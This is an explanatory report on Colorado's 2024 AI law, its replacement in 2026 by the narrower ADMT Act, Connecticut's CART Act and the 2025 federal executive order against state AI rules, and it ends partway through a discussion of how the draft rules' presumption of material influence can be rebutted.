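# Colorado and Connecticut's 2026 laws on artificial intelligence

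## Colorado's 2024 law and the federal order against state AI rules

Colorado and Connecticut each enacted a law on artificial intelligence (AI) in May 2026. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the "ADMT Act". It covers automated decision-making technology, which is software that processes personal data and produces scores, rankings or other outputs for use in decisions about people. The act replaces a broader Colorado law, Senate Bill 24-205 (the "2024 Act"), which was weeks from taking effect. On 27 May Governor Ned Lamont approved the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), also called the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act (the "CART Act"). Its 39 sections cover subjects including hiring software, layoffs, companion chatbots and the developers of the most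 powerful models. Both governors signed about five months after President Donald Trump directed federal agencies to act against state AI laws.

### Basic legal terms

Colorado and Connecticut both divide duties between developers and deployers. A developer makes, sells or substantially modifies a regulated system, and a deployer uses it. If an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, the software company is the developer and the employer is the deployer. The employer deals with the applicants but may know little about how the software ranks them, so the laws generally require developers to give information to deployers, and deployers to notify the people affected.

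Both states enforce these duties mainly through their existing consumer-protection statutes. Colorado's legislators classed a violation of the 2024 Act, and later of the ADMT Act, as a deceptive trade practice. Connecticut's legislators did much the same for most of the duties the CART Act places on businesses. The attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can then sue under the older statute.

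Neither Colorado law creates a private right of action, which would let affected individuals sue as well. A job applicant who never receives a required notice can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue the employer over the missing notice, although a suit under ordinary anti-discrimination law remains possible. Connecticut also left enforcement of most of its provisions to the attorney general alone. The exception is a set of rules on social media. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out that these fall under a consumer statute that lets individuals sue.

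Under preemption, federal law displaces state law. The doctrine rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which ranks the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state laws. Congress can preempt state law expressly by passing a statute that bars states from regulating a subject. Courts can also find a state law preempted because it conflicts with a federal one, for instance when a company could not obey both. Federal agencies can preempt state law by regulation, but only within the powers Congress has given them.

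### What the 2024 Act would have required

The 2024 Act was mainly about one harm, which it called algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines this as unlawful differential treatment or impact, from the use of an AI system, that disfavours people on the basis of age, race, sex, disability, religion, limited proficiency in English, reproductive health or another protected characteristic. Because the definition covers impact, the discrimination did not have to be intentional. A tenant-screening model that never receives an applicant's race may still reject one racial group far more often than another, and that would count as algorithmic discrimination wherever existing law makes it unlawful. Legislators exempted companies that test their own systems for bias, and those that use a system solely to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity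 or redress past discrimination.

Most of the duties applied to "high-risk" systems, which made consequential decisions or were a substantial factor in making them. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected a Colorado resident's access to education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or the cost or terms of these. A system was a "substantial factor" if its output assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome, even if it did not. The Act excluded systems intended for narrow procedural tasks. It also excluded spreadsheets, spell-checkers and spam filters, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one.

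Any person or company doing business in Colorado could be a developer or deployer, wherever its headquarters were. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), insurers counted as compliant with the Act if they were subject to the state's existing rules on insurers' use of algorithms and outside data. Banks and credit unions also counted as compliant if their regulators examined them under guidance on high-risk AI that met the Act's criteria.

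The Act's central obligation was for developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Reasonable care, a familiar standard from negligence law, depends on what a careful business would have done, so a discriminatory result would not by itself have proved a violation. The Act also created a rebuttable presumption. If a company had carried out the Act's specific duties and followed any rules from the attorney general, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

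For developers, the detailed requirements were largely about documentation. A developer had to give deployers:

- a statement of the system's foreseeable uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- summaries of the types of training data, and the measures taken to check that data for bias;
- an account of the system's limitations and of how the developer had evaluated it for performance and discrimination; and
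- instructions on how a person should monitor the system in use.

Developers also had to publish a summary of the high-risk systems they offered and how they managed the risk of discrimination. They could withhold trade secrets from these disclosures.

The law required more work of deployers than of developers. Each deployer needed a risk-management policy that named the principles, processes and staff it used to identify and reduce discrimination. The policy had to be reasonable given the deployer's size and a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The deployer also had to complete an impact assessment for each high-risk system, then repeat it at least once a year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment covered the system's purpose, its inputs and outputs, the metrics used to judge it, any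 foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the steps taken in response. Deployers had to keep these records for at least three years after they last used the system. Each system also needed a separate annual review to check that it was not discriminating.

The law also required developers and deployers to report algorithmic discrimination to the attorney general. A developer had 90 days to notify the attorney general and all known deployers after its own testing showed, or a deployer credibly reported, that a system in use had caused or probably caused such discrimination. A deployer that discovered discrimination also had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Rejected applicants can rarely see how a system treats other people, so these reports might have revealed problems that individual complaints would miss.

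Under the 2024 law, people assessed by high-risk systems would have dealt mostly with notices. For example, a landlord using such a system to screen someone applying for a flat would have had to tell the applicant before the decision, describe the system in plain language and explain any right to opt out of profiling under Colorado's privacy law. If the landlord then refused the application, it would have had to give the main reasons, including how far the system contributed, what data it processed and where the data came from. The applicant could have corrected wrong personal data and appealed. The appeal would have had to allow for human review if technically feasible, though the landlord could have refused an appeal that was not in the applicant's best interest.

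One duty also applied to systems that were not high-risk. Any business offering an AI system intended to interact with consumers had to make sure those consumers knew they were dealing with AI.

Lawyers called the 2024 Act the first comprehensive state AI law because it covered eight areas of life and applied to both developers and deployers of AI systems. Foley & Lardner's *Colorado Passes New AI Law to Protect Consumer Interactions* (2024) distinguished it from Utah's and Florida's AI laws as the first US legislation of its kind aimed at high-risk systems. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law* compared it with the European Union's AI Act and noted as a large difference that Colorado banned no uses of AI outright. The Act was comprehensive only in a relative sense, since it did not deal with synthetic media or with catastrophic risks from the most powerful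 models, both of which Connecticut's law addresses.

Much of Colorado's 2024 law will never apply, because the ADMT Act drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general, as the advocacy group EPIC noted in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

### The December 2025 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, before the 2024 Act had come into force. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework”* (2025) places it in a series of federal moves that began in January 2025, when Trump revoked President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets a policy of keeping national AI rules "minimally burdensome". It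 objects that 50 different state regimes are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some states push companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond state borders.

Colorado's law is the only state law that the order singles out. Trump wrote that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force developers to make their models give false answers so that no protected group experiences a "differential treatment or impact". The quotation omits the word "unlawful", which appears in the 2024 Act's definition, so a difference between groups was not enough on its own to count as algorithmic discrimination. The Act's duty of reasonable care also did not specify what outputs a model should produce. The worry has some basis, since a cautious developer might have adjusted a model's scores to narrow a gap between groups. But that would have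 been a company's response to legal risk, and whether the adjusted scores were "false" would depend on how accurate the original ones were.

The order gives federal agencies several tasks, most with deadlines. The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the federal policy. The order suggests grounds for these challenges, including that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it.

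The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws, identifying "onerous" ones and those the task force should consider. It had to identify at least the laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and those that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Commerce could also name state laws it considered helpful to innovation.

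The order tells Commerce to make states with listed laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funding, meaning money not for building networks, from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment Program, a federal programme to extend high-speed internet access. Other agencies must review their discretionary grants and decide whether they can attach similar conditions. A state with an existing conflicting law could then keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant runs.

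The order also gave tasks to two independent regulators. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to open a proceeding, within 90 days of Commerce's list, on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to issue a policy statement on how the federal ban on deceptive business practices applies to AI. The rationale for the FTC's task is that a state law requiring a model to alter truthful outputs forces its developer to deceive customers, so no developer could obey both that law and the federal ban. This argument holds only if the state law does require such alterations, which is disputed in Colorado's case.

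Finally, the order instructs two White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws. The bill must not propose to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most aspects of computing and data-centre infrastructure, or a state's own purchase and use of AI, and the advisers may add further exceptions. These exceptions apply only to the bill, not to the task force, the Commerce list or the funding conditions. Such a bill might well leave Connecticut's chatbot rules for minors in place, but the order would still allow the task force to challenge them in court.

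### Why the order cannot repeal a state law

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal executive branch. It can carry the force of law where the Constitution or a statute gives the president the necessary power, but this order cites no statute that allows a president to set aside state AI laws. Under the order, a national standard would come from Congress, and agencies must act "consistent with applicable law". The president cannot give orders to Colorado's legislature or attorney general, and a Colorado employer cannot cite the order as a reason to ignore a state statute.

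Each of the order's measures requires someone else to act before a state law loses any force. The task force can sue, but a judge decides whether the law is valid. The FCC can preempt state law only if Congress has given it authority over the subject, and an FTC policy statement gives the agency's view but does not bind the courts. The bill needs a majority in both houses of Congress. Agencies can impose conditions on grants only as far as the underlying statutes permit, a limit the order acknowledges for the broadband money. Even if a condition is valid, a state can give up the funds and keep its law.

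The order can still make a state AI law expensive to keep. It has also led the Justice Department to ask to intervene in a lawsuit that the AI company xAI brought against the 2024 Act.

### Effective dates

Under the Colorado General Assembly's text, the ADMT Act, including the clause that repeals and replaces the 2024 Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months after the 2024 Act's start date of 30 June 2026. Morrison Foerster (2026) nevertheless concluded that the 2024 Act will not take effect. The risk to businesses during those six months looked small because a federal court had already barred the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 Act until after a ruling in xAI's case, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports.

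Connecticut's sections on hiring software took effect on 1 October 2026, but their notice duties cover only systems that employers deploy from 1 October 2027. The table gives the main dates for both states, excluding Connecticut's education and research measures, many of which began by July 2026.

| Date | Colorado (ADMT Act) | Connecticut (CART Act) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | – | Rules on AI subscriptions, whistleblowers at frontier developers, labelling of synthetic media, AI-related layoff notices and state agencies' use of AI; automated hiring tools are no defence to a discrimination complaint |
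| 1 January 2027 | Act takes effect and applies to decisions made from this date; deadline for the attorney general's required rules | Rules on AI companions, including protections for minors; deadline for large frontier developers to set up anonymous internal reporting |
| 1 July 2027 | – | Work begins on a plan for a regulatory "sandbox" (testing of products under lighter rules) and on a pilot of independent checks on AI models |
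| 1 October 2027 | – | Disclosure and notice duties for automated hiring and employment tools deployed from this date |
| 1 January 2028 | – | Social-media rules, including limits on personalised feeds for minors |

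## How Colorado came to replace its 2024 law

The Colorado General Assembly passed the 2024 Act in four weeks, between 10 April and 8 May. Governor Polis signed it on 17 May, though according to EPIC he expressed "reservations". Soon afterwards, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, pledged in an open letter to revise the law and limit its unintended consequences. A year later the law was unchanged. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) told legislators that the 2024 bill would have benefited from more reflection and feedback, and that moving too quickly could put Colorado at a competitive disadvantage.

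Businesses objected to the level of detail in the required disclosures about discrimination risk, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). They also feared the right to appeal, and some companies and educational institutions warned that appeals would occupy most of their staff. Technology companies said the law would drive AI developers out of the state.

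Technology companies also complained that legislators had left them out of the process in 2024. Jesse Paul, one of two Colorado Sun reporters interviewed in *Inside the Lobbying Blitz Over Colorado's AI Law* (Lima-Strong, 2025), had followed the negotiations and thought this complaint was fair. But lobbyist registrations at the Colorado General Assembly list Amazon as "monitoring" the bill, along with AARP, which represents older Americans. The ACLU of Colorado, the teachers' union AFT Colorado and the security company ADT all registered as seeking to amend it. AFT Colorado's lobbyist registered only two days before the House vote.

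### Failed amendments and a delay in 2025

Rodriguez led a task force on the Act before the 2025 session, which ran from January to May. He then proposed a bill to amend the Act but dropped it when few of the participants supported it. A last-minute attempt to delay the Act also failed.

Polis called a special session for 21 August 2025. Its main purpose was to deal with cuts in federal funding, but he also asked legislators to reconsider the AI law. They introduced four competing bills, which Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act* describes:

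- Senate Bill 25B-004, from Rodriguez, would have rewritten the Act around transparency and disclosure.
- Senate Bill 25B-008 would have repealed the Act and substituted anti-discrimination language that applied to any technology.
- House Bill 25B-1008 would have repealed nearly all of the Act and kept only minimal disclosures.
- House Bill 25B-1009 would have limited the Act to employment and public safety, with a delay and new exemptions.

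The main contest was between Rodriguez's bill and House Bill 25B-1008, which had sponsors from both parties. Paul said people at the Capitol believed that smaller technology companies, venture capitalists and the governor's office backed the House bill. It soon stalled because Rodriguez controlled the Senate.

Rodriguez's own bill made concessions to business, including fewer reporting requirements. LexisNexis' *Possible Changes Coming to CO AI Law & More* (2025) reports that the bill would also have moved more of the burden from deployers to developers and, after changes in committee, delayed the Act until May 2026. The most contentious part was joint and several liability, which lets a person who wins a case against two companies collect the full damages from either one, even if the other was mostly to blame. A software company could therefore have had to pay for its customer's mistakes.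 Technology companies decided that the bill was worse than the 2024 Act and asked for a delay with no other changes.

Late on Sunday 24 August, consumer groups, unions and smaller technology companies seemed to have reached a deal to change the liability rule and narrow the definition of a consequential decision. The largest technology companies said the negotiators had shut them out, and the deal soon collapsed. Taylor Dolven, the other Sun reporter, said Rodriguez switched to supporting a delay partly because he had not fully understood how much state agencies themselves used AI. On 26 August legislators moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to Clark Hill's *Colorado's AI Law Delayed Until June 2026*.

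### Who lobbied in 2025

Using the secretary of state's data, Dolven counted 127 groups with paid lobbyists at the special session, many from the technology and healthcare industries. Business Law Today reports that Axios Denver, also using state records, found that more than 100 companies and organisations had hired roughly 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's bill. *The big winner of the special session?* (Bzdek, 2025) notes that the lobbyists outnumbered the state's 100 legislators by 50.

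These figures count clients and lobbyists, not money. Rodriguez later told a Senate committee that technology companies were spending "massive amounts of money" to influence AI policy, and that the total could have paid for a ballroom at the Capitol. *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the remark without a dollar figure.

Lobbyists' registered positions can also understate a client's interest. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists Amazon and Comcast as only "monitoring" House Bill 25B-1009, while the COLOR Action Fund, a reproductive-rights group, opposed it. Yet Amazon was among the companies that hired several lobbyists for the session.

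Technology companies, industry groups and venture capitalists argued that the Act would raise costs and hinder innovation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law Tests Gov. Jared Polis as Special Session Begins* (2025). Google, Verizon, PayPal, Intuit, Salesforce and Airbnb all had people at the Capitol. The state, Denver and Boulder chambers of commerce raised similar concerns about innovation and jobs. Dolven thought companies were worried that, with no federal law on the subject, other states might copy Colorado's.

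Unions and consumer groups wanted to keep the Act as it was. In a joint brief to legislators, Consumer Reports, the Colorado AFL-CIO (a federation of unions), the Center for Democracy and Technology and the workers' rights group Towards Justice warned that weakening or delaying the law would hurt consumers and workers, IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session* reports. They also accused large technology companies and venture capital groups of having "moved the goalposts during negotiations".

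The state's Democratic leaders disagreed among themselves. Polis, who made his fortune from internet businesses, supported a Republican proposal in Congress for a 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Weiser opposed the moratorium, along with other attorneys general from both parties, even though he disliked how Colorado had written its own law.

### The governor's working group

In October 2025 Governor Polis convened a new group to negotiate a replacement, on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. The group met largely in private, and its business and technology groups often disagreed with its civil-rights and labour groups. It published a proposal on 17 March 2026, which had strong support from the governor, according to Mayer Brown's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* (2026). Polis said the members had agreed unanimously.

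The proposal settled the liability dispute by making each company liable for its own share of the fault. A developer would not be at fault if a deployer used its system in a way the developer had not intended, marketed or agreed to by contract. Businesses would have to offer human review of appeals only "to the extent commercially reasonable". People would receive a notice when a system was in use, an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision, and a chance to correct wrong data. Only the attorney general could enforce these duties, and a business would have 90 days to fix a violation without paying a penalty. Loren Furman, the chamber's president and a member of the group, was particularly pleased with the liability rule and the lack of a private right of action.

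The civil-rights and labour groups agreed to drop the duty to prevent discrimination and the related assessments in return for these individual rights. Their bargaining position had probably weakened during the talks. President Trump had singled out Colorado's law in his December 2025 order, and critics blamed the law for the software company Palantir's decision in February 2026 to move its headquarters from Denver to Miami. The Sum & Substance repeats that criticism but quotes nothing from Palantir to support it. xAI challenged the Act in court in April, after the group had reached agreement, so the lawsuit could only have added to the pressure on the legislature. Rodriguez told the Senate committee that the new bill also reflected the Trump administration's decision to "go a different direction" on AI.

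### Senate Bill 26-189 in the legislature

Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman introduced the bill on Friday 1 May 2026, with the session due to end on 13 May. A Senate committee heard testimony the following Tuesday. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists the speakers and their positions, and none opposed the bill outright.

The supporters included the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition, the Colorado Technology Association, a teachers' union, and groups representing hospitals, emergency doctors and school executives. Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, a member of the working group, warned that changes could upset a compromise in which all sides had made concessions.

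Business and consumer groups both wanted amendments. The business groups were the Colorado Chamber, the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, and a trade association for the consumer-data industry. The others were Consumer Reports, Towards Justice, the Data & Society Research Institute, the Women's Foundation of Colorado and two labour organisations. No bank or insurer appears among the speakers, though some may have sent written testimony.

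Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado Legislature Kicks Off CAIA Rewrite Race* (2026) summarises the main requests for change. Some speakers criticised the cure period, in which a business could fix a violation before the state sued. Some wanted companies to disclose more. Others wanted a private right of action, because they doubted that the attorney general had enough staff to enforce the law alone.

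Labour groups took different positions on the compromise. The Gazette (2026) quotes Dennis Dougherty of the Colorado AFL-CIO, speaking for a coalition of labour and civic groups, as "cautiously optimistic" about it.

The committee approved the bill by 5 votes to 0. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records the rest of its passage:

- On 7 May the Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1.
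- On 9 May the House passed it, with an amendment, by 57 votes to 6.
- On 12 May the Senate accepted the House's change and passed the bill again, by 34 votes to 1.
- On 14 May Polis signed it.

The process took 13 days, less than the four weeks legislators spent on the 2024 bill. This time, though, the main interest groups had negotiated for months beforehand. Republicans, including Senate Minority Leader Cleave Simpson, also co-sponsored the bill.

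### What each side won in the text

Most of the concessions were already in the bill when Rodriguez and Coleman introduced it. The introduced text largely exempted hospitals and other healthcare bodies covered by federal privacy law, except in employment decisions. Schools could use their existing procedures for student records, and lenders could rely on federal credit notices that also met the state's requirements. For consumer groups, the text included a detailed definition of "meaningful" human review, which requires a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision.

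The biggest change from the working group's draft was to the cure period, and it favoured consumer groups. Rodriguez had compared the draft's 90-day period to a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The introduced bill cut it to 60 days, and the right to cure was to expire in 2030. Both provisions stayed the same after that.

The Senate then made several smaller changes, recorded in the Colorado General Assembly's engrossed text, the version that includes the Senate's amendments. The most important was a start date of 1 January 2027. The introduced bill had no general start date, although it gave developers until January to begin supplying documents. In Colorado, such a bill takes effect when it becomes law, so deployers would have had to comply as soon as Polis signed it. The amendment gave them more than seven extra months and postponed the repeal of the 2024 Act until 1 January 2027.

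Senators also reworded the clause on insurers. The introduced text could suggest that an insurer qualified for special treatment only if its affiliates were also subject to Colorado's rules on insurance algorithms. The new wording removes that suggestion, which looks like a modest gain for insurers. In the section on liability, senators replaced several references to "other law" with "existing law". A court might read this as covering only laws already in force, but it could also mean any law outside the act.

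The engrossed text also gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the 2026–27 financial year, on the assumption that it would need two-fifths of a full-time employee. This gives some support to the speakers who doubted that the state could enforce the law alone, although the law takes effect only halfway through that year.

The House changed the bill very little. Apart from renumbering and minor corrections, the signed text differs from the engrossed text mainly in specifying that the act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Legislators never added the private right of action or the broader disclosures that some speakers had requested.

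### The two acts compared

Legislators shifted the law's focus from preventing discrimination to informing people about decisions. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes a move away from broad governance and impact assessments towards targeted disclosures, explanations, correction rights and human review.

| Subject | 2024 Act | ADMT Act | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
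| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must use reasonable care | No such duty; other discrimination law still applies | Dropped |
| Risk management | Deployers need a policy and programme | No requirement | Dropped |
| Testing and review | Deployers assess each system's impact and review it annually for discrimination | No requirement | Dropped |
| Reports of discrimination | Developers and deployers notify the attorney general within 90 days | No requirement | Dropped |
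| Public summaries | Developers describe their high-risk systems and how they manage the risks | No requirement | Dropped |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Applies to any AI system intended to interact with consumers | No general requirement | Dropped |
| Systems covered | Those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in it | Those that materially influence a consequential decision | Changed |
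| Areas of life | Eight, including legal services | Seven, without legal services | Narrowed |
| Documents for deployers | Uses, limitations, training data, bias checks and evaluation | Uses, limitations, categories of training data and instructions | Kept, with less detail |
| Notice before a decision | Deployers must notify the person | Deployers must notify the person, but a prominent public notice is enough | Kept, with an easier option |
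| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons, the system's contribution, and the data and its sources | The decision and the system's role within 30 days; more detail on request | Kept, with changes |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Human review | Part of an appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable | Kept, with a new test |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Kept |
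| Cure period | None | 60 days where a cure is possible, with exceptions; expires in 2030 | Added |
| Fault in discrimination cases | No special rule | Developers and deployers share fault according to their conduct | Added |

The rewrite also omits a provision on diversity that the Justice Department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026).

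### Judgements of the new law

EPIC criticises the ADMT Act for removing many important safety and testing requirements, and for exempting many of the industries most likely to use automated decisions. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told the Senate committee that he was "not happy" with how much less comprehensive the bill was, and described it as "whittled down to no testing, no requirements".

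A story that Coleman told at the signing helps explain why critics value testing. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that he had applied for a job and heard nothing. Two weeks later he applied again under the name James instead of Rashad, and got the job. Coleman told the story in support of the new law, but he could see the difference in treatment only because he had applied twice. Under the ADMT Act, a rejected applicant can learn about only one decision, whereas the 2024 Act would have required employers to check for such differences every year.

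Supporters think businesses can follow the new law. Coleman said it protects consumers and "is reasonable for businesses to comply with", in a statement in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Furman presented the agreement as proof that people with opposing interests could settle a complex issue. At the signing, Rodriguez called his own 2024 law "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been a little ahead of his time.

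Supporters can also point out that the ADMT Act leaves existing anti-discrimination law in place. A company cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by showing that software influenced the decision or that it sent the required notices. But Colorado already had anti-discrimination law before 2024, so that law does not replace the duties that legislators removed. The ADMT Act may make the older law easier to use, since more people will learn that software affected a decision about them.

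The critics' strongest argument is about prevention. A company that never tests its software for bias may not know that it is discriminating, and the ADMT Act does not require it to check. It is harder to say how much discrimination the 2024 Act would have prevented, because its duties never took effect and depended on companies examining their own systems.

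## Which automated decisions Colorado's new law covers

The ADMT Act regulates "covered ADMT", meaning automated decision-making technology that a business uses to materially influence a consequential decision. Section 6-1-1701 of Colorado's statutes defines each part of that phrase. A business first has to check whether its technology counts as ADMT, then whether the decision is consequential, then whether the technology's output materially influences that decision, and finally whether the business belongs to an exempt sector.

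Suppose a Colorado employer licenses a tool to rank résumés. The tool ranks 200 applicants for a job. A recruiter interviews the top 20 and never reads the other 180 résumés.

### What counts as ADMT

The Colorado General Assembly defines ADMT as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. Someone must use that output "to make, guide, or assist a decision, judgment, or determination" about an individual. The technology does not have to make the decision itself or involve AI, so the résumé tool qualifies even if it only counts keywords. Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law* points out that the definition covers many programs that employers used long before the recent wave of AI tools.

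Legislators excluded 14 ordinary technologies, including calculators, databases, firewalls, spell-checkers and spam filters. Spreadsheets are excluded only if they require human analysis and do not use machine learning or large language models. A recruiter who uses a basic spreadsheet to sort applicants by years of experience is therefore not using ADMT.

The act also excludes a tool that a person uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. The exclusion would not cover software that summarises a résumé and then adds a score out of ten. A summary that describes an applicant as a weak communicator is harder to classify. It might go beyond summarising, because the attorney general's August proposals defined an "inference" to include any opinion or characterisation that the technology reaches.

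The definition excludes a general-purpose chatbot if nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended it for use in a consequential decision, and if its acceptable use policy forbids using its output in one. If a recruiter pastes 200 résumés into a chatbot and asks for the best 20, the exclusion probably would not protect the employer, whatever the chatbot's policy says, because the recruiter clearly intends to use the answer in a hiring decision.

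### Which decisions are consequential

A decision is consequential if it relates to a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation for something in one of the seven "covered domains" listed in the table. All the table's examples except the one on health care come from the August version of the draft rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). The attorney general heads this department.

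| Domain | Scope in the act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Enrolment or an educational opportunity | A school awards a student half of the tuition instead of a full scholarship |
| Employment | Work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship | An employer turns down a software developer for promotion |
| Housing | Lease or purchase of residential property in Colorado | A landlord asks one tenant for a $2,500 deposit when some others paid $1,500 |
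| Finance | A financial or lending service | A bank sends overdue credit card debt to collections |
| Insurance | Underwriting, pricing, coverage, claims and other decisions that affect benefits | A claims administrator denies a home insurance claim |
| Health care | Health-care services | A clinic declines to take on a patient |
| Government | Essential services and public benefits, including eligibility and renewal | An agency cuts a household's energy subsidy |

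The act does not define a financial or lending service. The August draft listed loans, money transfers, bank accounts, check cashing and instalment plans in Rule 2.2. It did not list debt collection, although one of its examples was about collections. The rules the department adopted in November expressly include loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Lenders therefore have to check how they use software on existing accounts as well as new applications.

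A decision about prices or other terms can also be consequential, but only if the terms differ between people and are reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access. The landlord's deposit might meet this test if the extra $1,000 would stop the tenant from taking the flat, but a difference of a few dollars probably would not.

The decision must also be about a "consumer", a term that includes employees and job applicants who live in Colorado. Littler reads the act as excluding independent contractors and any applicant or employee who lives elsewhere. The text supports the firm's reading on contractors, because the employment domain requires a possible employer-employee relationship. The reading is less certain for non-residents, because the definition of a consumer also includes "any individual" whose access to an opportunity in Colorado is evaluated by a company doing business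 there. That could well describe someone in Kansas who applies for a job in Denver.

Several kinds of decision are not consequential:

- routine matters such as scheduling, customer-service triage and classroom personalisation, if they do not materially influence access to a covered opportunity or its price;
- advertising, marketing, product recommendations, search and content moderation;
- fraud prevention, including identity checks; and
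- cybersecurity, and controls against money laundering and terrorist financing.

The act also excludes compliance with economic sanctions. This exclusion covers facial recognition only if its sole purpose is to confirm someone's identity.

The advertising exclusion covers software that decides who sees a job advert. The act does not treat this as a hiring decision, even though it can affect who applies. The fraud exclusion is also broad. If a lender refuses a loan because its fraud software wrongly flagged an honest applicant, the lender could argue that the act does not apply.

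None of these exclusions applies to the résumé case. The recruiter is selecting people for an employment opportunity, and the 180 applicants who get no interview have lost their chance at the job.

### What "materially influence" means

Most of the argument over the act's scope has been about material influence. Under the statute, the output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision (a "non-de minimis factor") and must affect the outcome, for example by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying". Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. Legislators allowed the attorney general to clarify the definition with presumptions, examples and objective indicators.

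Technology companies wanted him to narrow it. In July the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argued that the statute's threshold was significantly lower than those in comparable rules, such as California's. CCIA's *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemkaing* (2026) warned that the uncertainty could disrupt ordinary commercial and employment operations.

In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two possible standards for when a factor is de minimis and asked for public comment on them. Under Standard 1, a factor would be de minimis only if its impact on the outcome was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and not just because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor would be de minimis if it was not a "substantial factor", which could be the case if other, independent factors played a "significantly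 larger role".

Suppose an employer gives an AI score 15% of the weight in a hiring decision and an interview 85%. The score would count under Standard 1, since 15% is enough to change the result in a close contest. Under Standard 2 the employer could argue that the interview played a significantly larger role and that the act therefore did not apply.

The department chose Standard 2 in its revised draft of 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed the choice on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation. The 2024 Act also used the phrase "substantial factor", with a broader meaning, and Connecticut uses it for hiring tools.

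Standard 2 is a generous reading for businesses. Lawyers normally use "de minimis" to mean trivial, and a factor can be more than trivial without being substantial, so a court might decide that the department has narrowed the statute too far. The department could respond that a separate clause already excludes trivial uses, so "de minimis" would add little if it also meant trivial.

### The presumption and how to rebut it

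Applicants and the attorney general can't easily find out how much a recruiter relied on a score, so the draft rules use a presumption. Under Rule 6.1 of the October draft, an output was presumed to have materially influenced a decision if it was about the individual, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. The August proposals contained much the same presumption under both standards. They also covered outputs that screened the information a decision-maker received, so an employer could not avoid coverage by hiding the scores from its recruiter.

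The two standards differed more in how a business could rebut the presumption. Under Standard 1, it could show that the decision-maker:

- recorded a judgement before the output was available;
- never saw the output;
- made a decision that was inconsistent with it; or
- relied on a documented and consistently applied cut-off, such as a minimum grade average.

Other persuasive evidence of independent judgement would also have counted.

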